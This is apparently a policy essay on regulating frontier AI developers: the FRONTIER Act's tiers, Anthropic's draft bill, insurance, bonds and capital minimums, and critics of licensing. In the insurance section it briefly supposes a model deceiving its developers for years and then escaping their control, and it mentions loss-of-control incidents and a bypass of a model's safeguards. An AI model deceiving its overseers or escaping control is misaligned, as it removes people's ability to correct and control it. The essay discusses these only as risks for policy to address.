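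The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days for ordinary incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The commentary also notes that three of the four kinds of incident count even if they cause no harm. Examples include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model.

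A developer enters the middle tier, that of "large" frontier developers, when it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must then:

- publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects the weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
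- hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework;
- send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- register, name its main owners and pay a fee.

The summaries fill part of the gap left by bills that examine a model only before release. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no power to reject a truthful and complete filing on safety grounds, so registration is not a licence. Failure to register costs $10,000 a day. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting and framework rules is $1 million a day for each violation, in both the lowest and highest tiers. Anthropic's framework would instead scale penalties with global revenue, so that they could also deter large firms.

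The top tier begins when revenue exceeds $5 billion and AI development spending reaches $10 billion, again over 36 months. These "very large" developers must meet all the lower tiers' duties and also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor. The middle-tier auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, while the verification organisation judges whether the company's framework and practices are good enough.

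The assessor reports at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the assessor's opinion and main findings to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system.

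Firms covered from the start get longer to prepare than firms that qualify later. Middle-tier duties begin one year after enactment or 90 days after the firm first qualifies, whichever is later. The bill recalculates each developer's position on the first day of every month. If it became law on 1 July 2027, a company that was already large enough would have until 1 July 2028, while one that first qualified on 1 March 2029 would have until 30 May 2029. In the top tier, the year starts when an assessor with room for a client is first licensed, and firms that qualify later also get 90 days.

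Ninety days is a short time to write a framework and find an auditor, but a company can see well in advance that its spending is approaching $1 billion. The lowest tier has no grace period, so a small developer that crosses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP must be ready to report as soon as it releases the model or discovers an incident, although the forms are much simpler.

### A laboratory with money but no revenue

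Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI research in each of the last three years. It has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, uses it only internally and has no revenue.

California's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the laboratory is exempt from them. The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act has thresholds for both revenue and spending, and a developer must meet both. The laboratory spends six times the required amount but has no revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier. Under Anthropic's framework, meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold is enough. The laboratory spends twice the required amount each year, so it would owe the full set of duties.

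California's heavier duties apply to developers that pass both the computation test and the revenue test. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act apply to developers that pass those two tests and the spending test. Anthropic's framework applies to developers that pass the computation test and at least one of the other two.

In the lowest federal tier, the laboratory would have very few duties. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to others, which this laboratory has not done. Only large developers have to summarise the risks of internal use. The laboratory would have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its work in an emergency, but it would not have to tell officials beforehand how it was testing or guarding the model.

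Investors fund laboratories long before they have customers. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions that Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, was reportedly worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words. That valuation doesn't show how much the company spent, which may have been far less than the laboratory in the example.

For existential risk, the "or" test is better. A revenue condition is meant to spare companies that cannot afford the duties, but a laboratory that has raised $6 billion can afford an auditor. Revenue mainly measures a company's sales, while spending is a better guide to what it may be able to build. A laboratory trying to reach superhuman AI before selling anything is also among the projects that people worried about extinction would most want examined.

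Anthropic's framework does cover more developers that are harmless. A software company might earn $600 million a year from AI products and train a modest model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would have cost about $14 million in computation in 2024. The company would fall under the framework on revenue alone. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

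He would be right about a computation threshold on its own, because reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP gets cheaper every year. But if the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, it would not cover a start-up with $5 million in revenue and $20 million in spending, however cheap computation became. The framework also adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation. Congress could protect start-ups more simply by keeping the FRONTIER Act's middle tier at $1 billion in spending and dropping the revenue condition. That would add only developers that have spent at least $1 billion while earning $50 million or less, and there cannot be many.

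### When companies write their own standards

Critics of graduated duties object that developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises little can keep its promises and pass its audit. Even Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has said "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", as CFO Dive reported after Anthropic disclosed security breaches caused by its models.

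Supporters reply that nobody yet knows the right tests well enough to write them into law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main task for now may be to help the public and officials understand the risks. If every large developer publishes a framework, outsiders can compare them and see which company has promised least. This is a fair defence of a first law, but publicity works only if customers, investors or officials respond to it, so it puts less pressure on a company with no customers.

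The FRONTIER Act addresses more of the objection than the state laws do. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a company would have to promise something. In the middle tier, much depends on how strict those requirements are. In the top tier, the assessor judges the framework itself.

The FRONTIER Act still has two weaknesses. First, it would fine a very large developer for failing to respond to its assessor's recommendations, but it contains no express fine for rejecting them, although later regulations might make corrective action compulsory. Second, the assessor's standard is permissive because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would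 be $10 billion. Developers of more valuable models could therefore defend greater risks. Including extinction in such a comparison would require someone to estimate its probability and decide how to value the loss.

Anthropic's draft is more open to the objection. Laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the draft sets no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own framework in June, Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

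Hashim (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that business interests won out over the company's safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company ultimately wants in law. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a company circulating a bill shows what it is willing to ask for. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge the draft by its text.

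### Developers just below the line

A developer that has spent $990 million has much lighter duties than one that has spent $1 billion, although the two may be equally dangerous. This jump is smaller with tiers than with a licence, because a developer just below the middle tier must still report on its models and incidents.

Developers have more incentive to stay below the computation threshold than the revenue threshold. A company that has spent $1 billion has little reason to hold its three-year revenue under $50 million to avoid an audit, since the lost sales would probably cost far more. But a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could cut it by 6 per cent, lose little in performance and avoid every duty in the bill. Even a company that has spent $20 billion could do this, because all three tiers apply only to developers that cross the computation threshold. The purely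 financial trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would stop rich developers from avoiding the duties this way.

A company might instead divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates together. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company that directly owned its AI subsidiary might argue that the two are not affiliates. Congress should correct the wording before it passes the bill.

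A trigger based on past spending also delays the duties of a fast-growing developer. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion and spends $250 million a month. Even if it found customers at once, it would take four months to spend $1 billion, and its framework would be due three months later, after it had spent about $1.75 billion. If the trigger counted planned spending, the duties would apply from the start, though officials would have to rely on the company's budget.

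None of these repairs helps if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law aimed at large companies would then be insufficient, and that they have no very good answer for the many developers behind the frontier. They recommend heavy investment in protecting vital infrastructure, and they expect the largest companies to need special supervision anyway. That is a reasonable reply about the largest companies, but it does not defend the central assumption of graduated duties, that risk grows with a developer's size. If a $10 million project can cause a catastrophe, rules that spare small developers leave that risk unaddressed.

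### Before the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties but has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and that the House referred it the same day to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Anthropic's text is still a private draft, one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

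In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. In September, Semafor reported a growing private view that only their bill had a chance of passing before 2027, but the talks soon stalled.

Much of the disagreement concerns state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. The FRONTIER Act covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and preserves some state laws, including those that protect children.

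Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on those three subjects. Stanciuc reported that, after days of criticism, the company admitted its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Cimino's statement, some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any bill unless it restrains state or federal regulation. A law strong enough to satisfy the safety groups may therefore have to include some limits on state rules to win those members' votes.

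Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. This favours a proposal that already has Republican sponsors over a stricter one from a single party. Meanwhile, states are acting without Congress, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

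## The case for insurance, bonds and minimum capital

Graduated duties are lightest for the smallest developers. Supporters of financial requirements object that a small developer may be the careless one because it has so little to lose. They would let any developer build a powerful model if it can offer a financial guarantee, so that no official has to judge whether the model is safe. The guarantee could be enough assets, an insurance policy, or a bond (money that the developer either deposits or pays another company to guarantee).

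### Too little to lose

A company is judgment-proof when the harm it may cause exceeds its assets. It can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. This distorts the person's decisions about whether to take up the activity and how much care to take.

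In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that care, *h* is the harm and *y* is the injurer's assets. The expected cost to society is *x* plus *p*(*x*) times *h*. The injurer's expected cost is *x* plus *p*(*x*) times the smaller of *y* and *h*. If *y* is smaller than *h*, the injurer spends too little on care and goes ahead with some projects that are worth less than they cost society.

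Suppose an AI project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, or 0.2 per cent if the developer spends $40 million on care. That spending cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, a saving to society of $80 million. A careful project therefore costs society $60 million in total, $40 million for care and $20 million in expected harm, and should go ahead if it is worth more than that.

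A firm with less than $10 billion can lose only its assets, so taking care saves it 0.8 per cent of those assets. That covers the $40 million cost of care only if the firm has at least $5 billion. A firm with $2 billion would spend $40 million to save $16 million, so it takes no care. It then expects to pay 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it will start a project worth $50 million even though the project causes $100 million of expected harm.

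### An asset floor compared with an insurance policy

The government could bar any firm with less than $5 billion in capital from the project. Every remaining firm would then find it worthwhile to pay for precautions. But suppose the $2 billion firm has a project worth $200 million. Society would gain $100 million from it even if the firm took no precautions, and the capital requirement would prevent that gain.

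Compulsory insurance can keep the firm in the market. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover is $20 million with care and $100 million without. The firm therefore spends $40 million on care to save $80 million in premium, which brings its total cost to $60 million. This equals the project's cost to society, so the firm goes ahead with the project worth $200 million and drops the one worth $50 million.

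The table shows what the $2 billion firm does under each rule.

| Rule | Project worth $200 million | Project worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Goes ahead without care; society gains $100 million | Goes ahead without care; society loses $50 million |
| $5 billion asset floor | Shut out, wrongly | Shut out, rightly |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can observe care | Goes ahead with care; society gains $140 million | Stays out, rightly |
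| Full insurance, but the insurer cannot observe care | Goes ahead without care; society gains $100 million | Stays out, rightly |

Shavell proves the general result behind the third row, that the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset floor if insurers can observe how careful people are. In his model, a floor only removes the people who would have been least careful and never makes anyone more careful.

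He shows that some floor is still justified when the average value of the activity to those who might take it up is less than the expected harm if they take no care. In the example, the average project would have to be worth less than $100 million. The best floor is always lower than the harm itself. A firm with $9.9 billion would bear almost the whole loss, so it already takes almost as much care as it should. Excluding such firms would prevent very little harm and lose some good projects.

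A firm below the minimum might raise more capital, and Shavell notes that this makes a high minimum less wasteful. But raising the capital is expensive. Suppose the $2 billion firm raises another $3 billion and leaves it in the bank, and its investors want a return 6 percentage points higher than the bank pays. The idle money then costs the firm $180 million a year, three times the combined cost of care and insurance.

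The case for insurance weakens when the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes. The insurer then has to set the premium as if the firm takes no precautions, and being insured can lead the firm to stop taking them, an effect economists call moral hazard. A firm with $6 billion and no insurance will spend $40 million on precautions because they save it $48 million in expected losses. If the law makes it buy a policy for the full $10 billion, it has nothing of its own at stake and no reason to spend the $40 million, so expected harm rises by $80 million. Shavell adds a less obvious version of the effect: paying the premium leaves the firm with less of its own money to lose, which weakens its reason to take care. He finds that when insurers cannot observe care, either the asset floor or the insurance requirement may be better, depending on the numbers.

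Insurance can also exclude people who have a worthwhile project but cannot afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, because they can borrow against future profits. A start-up with $10 million in the bank and a project worth $200 million could raise the $60 million if investors believed in the project. AI start-ups have been unusually good at raising money before they make a profit. A university group or charity that gives its model away is in a worse position, because the people who benefit don't pay for it, which leaves no profits to repay a lender.

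### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely but does not change its size. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care reduces an accident's size but not its likelihood, and their results are less favorable to poor firms.

In a variant of the example, the probability of an accident is always 1 per cent, but spending $40 million on care reduces the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion. Care is worth as much to society as before. A firm with $5 billion could easily pay for a $2 billion accident. But with care it expects to bear $60 million ($40 million of precautions plus 1 per cent of $2 billion), and without care it expects to lose only $50 million (1 per cent of its $5 billion), so it prefers to risk bankruptcy. Care is financially worthwhile only for firms with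 at least $6 billion, three times the damage that a careful firm would do.

Any firm below that line, even slightly, takes no care. Admitting a firm that is slightly too poor does little harm in Shavell's model but can do great harm in Kim and Koh's, so the best policy in their model may be to admit only firms rich enough to take care. In the example, that policy is best if the projects worth at least $60 million are worth less than $100 million on average. If they are worth more, a lower floor is better.

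Security against theft mostly makes an AI disaster less likely, which is how precautions work in Shavell's model. Monitoring users and withdrawing an AI system quickly limit the damage, which is how they work in Kim and Koh's model. A real developer needs both kinds of precaution, so neither model is enough to determine how high a minimum requirement should be.

Kim and Koh agree with Shavell that letting firms use insurance is at least as good as requiring them to hold the assets themselves, and usually better. In their model, a firm with only $60 million could enter the market and would take proper care under a $6 billion requirement that it could meet with insurance. This result depends on an unusual insurance policy that pays a fixed sum after any accident, so a firm that has limited the damage keeps the difference. An ordinary liability policy pays only for the damage, so a fully insured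 firm would have no such reason to take care unless its insurer monitored it.

### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence on small firms comes from the oil industry. A driller that goes bankrupt can leave unplugged wells and polluted ground for others to clean up. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

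Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to compare how firms responded. Small firms, which had the most to gain from bankruptcy protection, produced less after the change, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

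These results fit Shavell's account of both decisions. The production that stopped resembles the $50 million project, which made sense only while someone else bore the risk. The study also confirms that such a rule shifts business from small firms to large ones. That shift was probably a gain in Texas because the larger firms were cleaner, although critics of safety hurdles would count it as a drawback.

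It is harder to be confident that insurance would work for AI. Texas had many drillers and many past accidents, so an insurer could compare one firm's record with another's. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and none has yet caused a disaster on the scale the insurance would cover.

The amount of cover also matters, because a bond that is too small still costs the company money but leaves most of the risk with the public. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes the bonds that the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, collects from companies before they begin to operate, based on how many wells they have. In one year of the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion went bankrupt in Texas and abandoned many wells. Virginia Palacios, who directs the group Commission Shift, expected taxpayers to pay for plugging them.

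### Minimum capital for new businesses

Many governments require firms in certain trades to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, lists builders, pesticide sprayers, carriers of hazardous waste, insurers and banks. He concludes that such rules can help when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as people who live near a chemical spill, but generally do harm when the victims are its customers.

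Customers can protect themselves by paying less for a risky product or refusing to buy it. If they cannot see how much a firm owns, rich firms have a reason to publish certified accounts, because buyers will pay more to a seller that could compensate them. The next richest firms then publish theirs too, so as not to look poor, and eventually almost every firm does. A legal minimum for capital adds no protection and shuts out small, efficient firms.

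A strong argument against a general capital requirement for AI companies is that a customer harmed by a product, such as a business given bad tax advice by a chatbot, can choose a better one next time. But if a criminal uses the model to make a disease, the victims are outsiders, most of whom will never have heard of the developer. A financial requirement should therefore cover only harm to outsiders.

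A low minimum would be worse than none because it would keep some newcomers out without making anyone more careful. Suppose the law required every AI developer to hold $1 million. A founder with $200,000 could not start. A founder with $1 million could, but the $40 million of care in the example would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $8,000.

### What nuclear insurers did

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a new technology that might cause a catastrophe. At first, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, directed legal claims to a single responsible party, and committed government money to losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their funds in a joint body, American Nuclear Insurers.

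*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning they would be liable even if they had done nothing wrong. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from other companies involved. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure against it.

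*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a longer and more cautious paper, examines how well nuclear insurers have done their job. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly, and it charges more for reactors that perform badly. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports. A 1981 study found that nuclear insurance premiums at the time implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

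The history of nuclear insurance suggests that, when they have to, insurers can observe how careful their clients are. But the government also licensed and inspected the reactors, so a dangerous operator had to satisfy both regulators and insurers. Insurers' losses were also limited, and the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay, adjusted for inflation, has not risen much since 1957.

The liability cap is difficult to copy. It made it feasible for companies to enter the industry, but a low cap also removes their reason to take care. If the law limited liability in the worked example to $2 billion, spending $40 million on care would reduce the premium by only $16 million, so no firm would do it. In 2024 Trout argued that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers any more careful. That may well be right, but no insurer could cover anything near that sum, so the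 developer's own assets or the government would have to cover the rest.

### Whether AI developers could pay

In a 2025 paper, Trout asks whether AI companies are judgment-proof, using as a test a liability of $20 billion, about the most that insurers will cover for any company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many start-ups could not. Mistral and Cohere, for example, had annualised revenues of roughly $30 million and $100 million. xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay because it had costly processors and a very rich owner. OpenAI's position was unclear because it had little cash but could perhaps raise more.

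These figures date from mid-2025, and the largest start-ups have grown a lot since then. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but by the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The companies that still couldn't pay $20 billion in damages are mostly newcomers and firms behind the frontier.

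The $20 billion figure is based on how much insurers can pay, not how much damage AI might cause. If a model helped to cause a pandemic that did $2 trillion of damage, every developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Even a company with $400 billion could pay only a fifth of them.

Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason for compulsory insurance, but he found other problems at least as serious: developers are racing for a market they expect to be vast, safety research helps their rivals as much as themselves, and the founders who succeed may be those who most underestimate the danger. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. If he is right, a minimum capital rule would do little to make the leading developers safer, and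 it would certainly exclude poorer ones.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who has written on AI liability, treats the judgment-proof problem as more central, according to Trout. Weil would have insurance pay only after a developer has used up its own assets. This avoids the moral hazard in the worked example, because the $6 billion firm would lose its own $6 billion before the policy covered the remaining $4 billion, so it would still take care.

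Liability rules can also influence a start-up through its backers. Shavell discusses making a parent company or lender share the liability, which gives it a reason to insist on care if it can observe what the firm does. A large technology company that finances a small AI developer may be able to observe more than any insurer. But it may also decide that small developers aren't worth the risk, and a start-up without a rich backer would gain nothing from the rule.

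### Designing an insurance requirement

Companies do not buy insurance against catastrophes on their own. Trout expects existing policies to exclude harm from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payout for any one event. A law that only required AI companies to buy liability insurance would mostly increase cover for small mishaps. He thinks a requirement of about $100 million that allowed such exclusions would achieve very little.

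He prefers a requirement that applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover. It would also forbid a developer to use a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures nobody else. Otherwise, the largest firms would insure themselves and carry on as before, while smaller rivals would have to find an outside insurer.

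Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked insurers what they would sell. A few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects nobody to offer much more than $500 million. If $2 billion of cover were available at the same rate, it would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year. Google could easily pay that, but the expense could put a new developer out of business.

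Insurance excludes fewer good projects than an asset floor only if its price is close to the true risk. In the worked example, a fair premium was 0.2 per cent. At 6 per cent, $10 billion of cover would cost $600 million, and the $2 billion firm would have to abandon its $200 million project after all. If no insurer will sell the policy, the requirement has the same effect as banning the project.

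Trout proposes that the government create a supply of insurance as well as the demand for it. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If developers refused, it would force existing insurers to create a pool like the nuclear one. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members, who would also have reason to share safety research and check on one another. Trout also suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance, in proportion to their activity.

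A mutual would need careful rules on admission, because the leading developers would own the company that decides whether a newcomer gets cover and what it has to pay. Trout's earlier paper mentions regulating premiums to prevent abuse of a monopoly. The law should also oblige the mutual to cover any developer that meets published conditions.

### Whether insurers can judge the risk

The benefits of insurance in Shavell's model depend on what the insurer can observe. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, critics whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers will be able to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Cyber insurers mostly set prices by crude measures, such as a company's size and industry.

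Trout accepts much of this, but replies that even a crude price makes a company pay for some of the risk before it goes ahead. In the fourth row of the table, for example, a uniform premium still stops the $50 million project, though it doesn't make anyone more careful. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack specific protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that rely on passwords alone. This restores some of the incentive for care, at least for precautions that an outsider can check.

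Insurers have done reasonably well with dangers they knew about and badly with dangers they had not imagined. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

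Trout points out that governments and markets did not foresee these events either. This is fair, but a small, new AI developer's premium could still multiply overnight because of another company's accident.

Insurers' incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an insurer gains whenever there is less harm. Under the more common rule of negligence, a company pays only if it was not careful enough, which courts often judge by the normal practice of the industry. A single insurer for the whole industry might therefore prefer to keep normal practice undemanding. For this reason, compulsory insurance for AI works best with strict liability, at least for catastrophes.

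### Insuring against extinction

The most obvious objection is that nobody can insure against human extinction. An insurer that covered it would collect premiums but never have to pay out, because nobody would be left to make a claim. It could therefore charge almost nothing, however dangerous the model was, and the price would give the developer no reason to be careful.

Trout agrees that extinction is uninsurable. His main reply is that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the largest ones. This is true of security against theft, which an insurer facing a $2 billion claim for a stolen model would demand. The same insurer has much less reason to ask whether a model might deceive its developers for years and then escape their control, because that could happen without any earlier accident that the insurer would have to pay for.

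The law can impose part of the penalty before a disaster happens. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers liable for events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses" as well as for those that did. Suppose that there are ten near misses for every $10 billion disaster, and that a court charges the developer $1 billion for each near miss and nothing for the disaster. Without care, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion bill. If care costs $40 million and prevents four near misses in five, it cuts the expected bill by $80 million. The $2 billion firm can afford the penalty, so it takes care even without insurance.

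This is the most promising answer to the judgment-proof problem, and it can work before a catastrophe happens. But it gives developers a strong reason to hide their near misses, so it would need compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also fails if the first serious loss of control is one from which people cannot recover.

The government could instead act as the insurer and charge developers a premium for the risk of extinction. Trout describes this as in effect a tax, with the money going to safety work. The rate would be hard to set. If officials value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a project they think has a one in a million chance of killing everyone would be charged $8 billion. At one in a hundred million, the charge would be $80 million. No current method can distinguish between these two probabilities, and most start-ups could pay neither sum. An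 official who chose the higher estimate would effectively be refusing almost every developer a licence.

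## The case against any gate on development

Licences, insurance requirements and capital minimums are gates that a developer must pass before it may train or release a model. Some critics oppose any such gate. Most of them accept that AI could do great harm but think a gate would stop the wrong people. They want governments to regulate how people use models instead, and to protect what an attacker might damage.

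Critics of a gate on development have different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments could not enforce a licensing system and that trying to do so would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because he thinks wide access is itself a protection. Investors want start-ups to be able to enter the market cheaply and quickly. Guha and colleagues do not reject regulation, but they warn that it can defeat its own aims.

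### Rules that miss the harm

In a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. A licence for chatbots would have left that information easy to find. It also would not have covered a smaller, specialised model that produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

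The comparison with Wikipedia applies only to the chatbots of 2023. Current models can carry out long series of actions as well as supply facts, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison with them, and the result might be different.

Safety rules can also undermine safety. Stanford HAI warns that licensing could impede useful safety research by burdening people with few resources. For example, a university group needs access to a large model to study whether large models deceive their users.

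a16z, a venture capital firm, expects AI to speed up economic growth and scientific discovery, so in its view the public loses whenever a good product has to wait for permission. The firm also invests in AI start-ups and would lose money if rules made them less profitable. Like a judgment-proof company, it can lose only a limited sum, so it has reason to accept more risk than the public should.

That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument applies to fewer rules than it seems to. A rule that begins at $1 billion in AI spending, as the FRONTIER Act's middle tier does, wouldn't apply to a start-up with $20 million. And not all entrepreneurs oppose regulation. Oren Etzioni, a professor who has founded AI companies, told Schlott in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that he was terrified of rules made out of fear, but he agreed that AI should be regulated.

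### Developers who would not apply

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the problem with enforcing licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A malicious developer will not apply for a licence, so officials have to find the developer themselves, probably by monitoring the data centres where companies train models. Monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper.

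Their example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developer trained it on 384 processors for 60 days, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they list. They put the true cost below $1 million because large customers pay less. They also note that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, an ability that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Too many groups could then afford it for anyone to police them, so licensing would delay its spread by a few years at most.

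Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, goes further and calls limits on computation impossible to enforce. People could pool their gaming processors over the internet to train a model, so a government would have to monitor private computers as well as data centres. This claim is too strong for the largest models, because volunteers with slow connections could hardly supply the computation for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But a government that wanted to control a small, cheap model would face the problem Howard describes.

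A larger gap in the enforcement argument is its assumption that the danger comes from people who would break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic would apply for licences, so if one of them lost control of a model, the rule would have applied to the company responsible, even if it bound only law-abiding developers.

### Power for the few who pass

Howard starts from the fact that a language model is a general-purpose tool. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never be used to send a blackmail threat, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, the public will get only a restricted service, such as a chat window, while the developer's own staff keep the full model. The staff can retrain it, examine its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead over the public grows.

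If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, employees of licensed developers would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including their regulators. Others would try to obtain the model weights through bribery, blackmail, theft or infiltration. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world because it would decide who could build such models.

This part of the case gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous, so supporters of licensing can't easily dismiss it. But abolishing the gate would still leave the full models with a few companies, because almost no one else can afford frontier training. The public would have what those companies have only if they openly released the strongest weights.

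The critics also fear how governments would use the power to stop a model. In June 2026, for example, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable, an Anthropic model. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and a second model, Mythos, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, and the company complied by switching both off for every customer (Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes the order).

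The government lifted the controls within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The episode shows that fear of arbitrary power is reasonable, but it happened without a licensing law. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might have restrained the officials.

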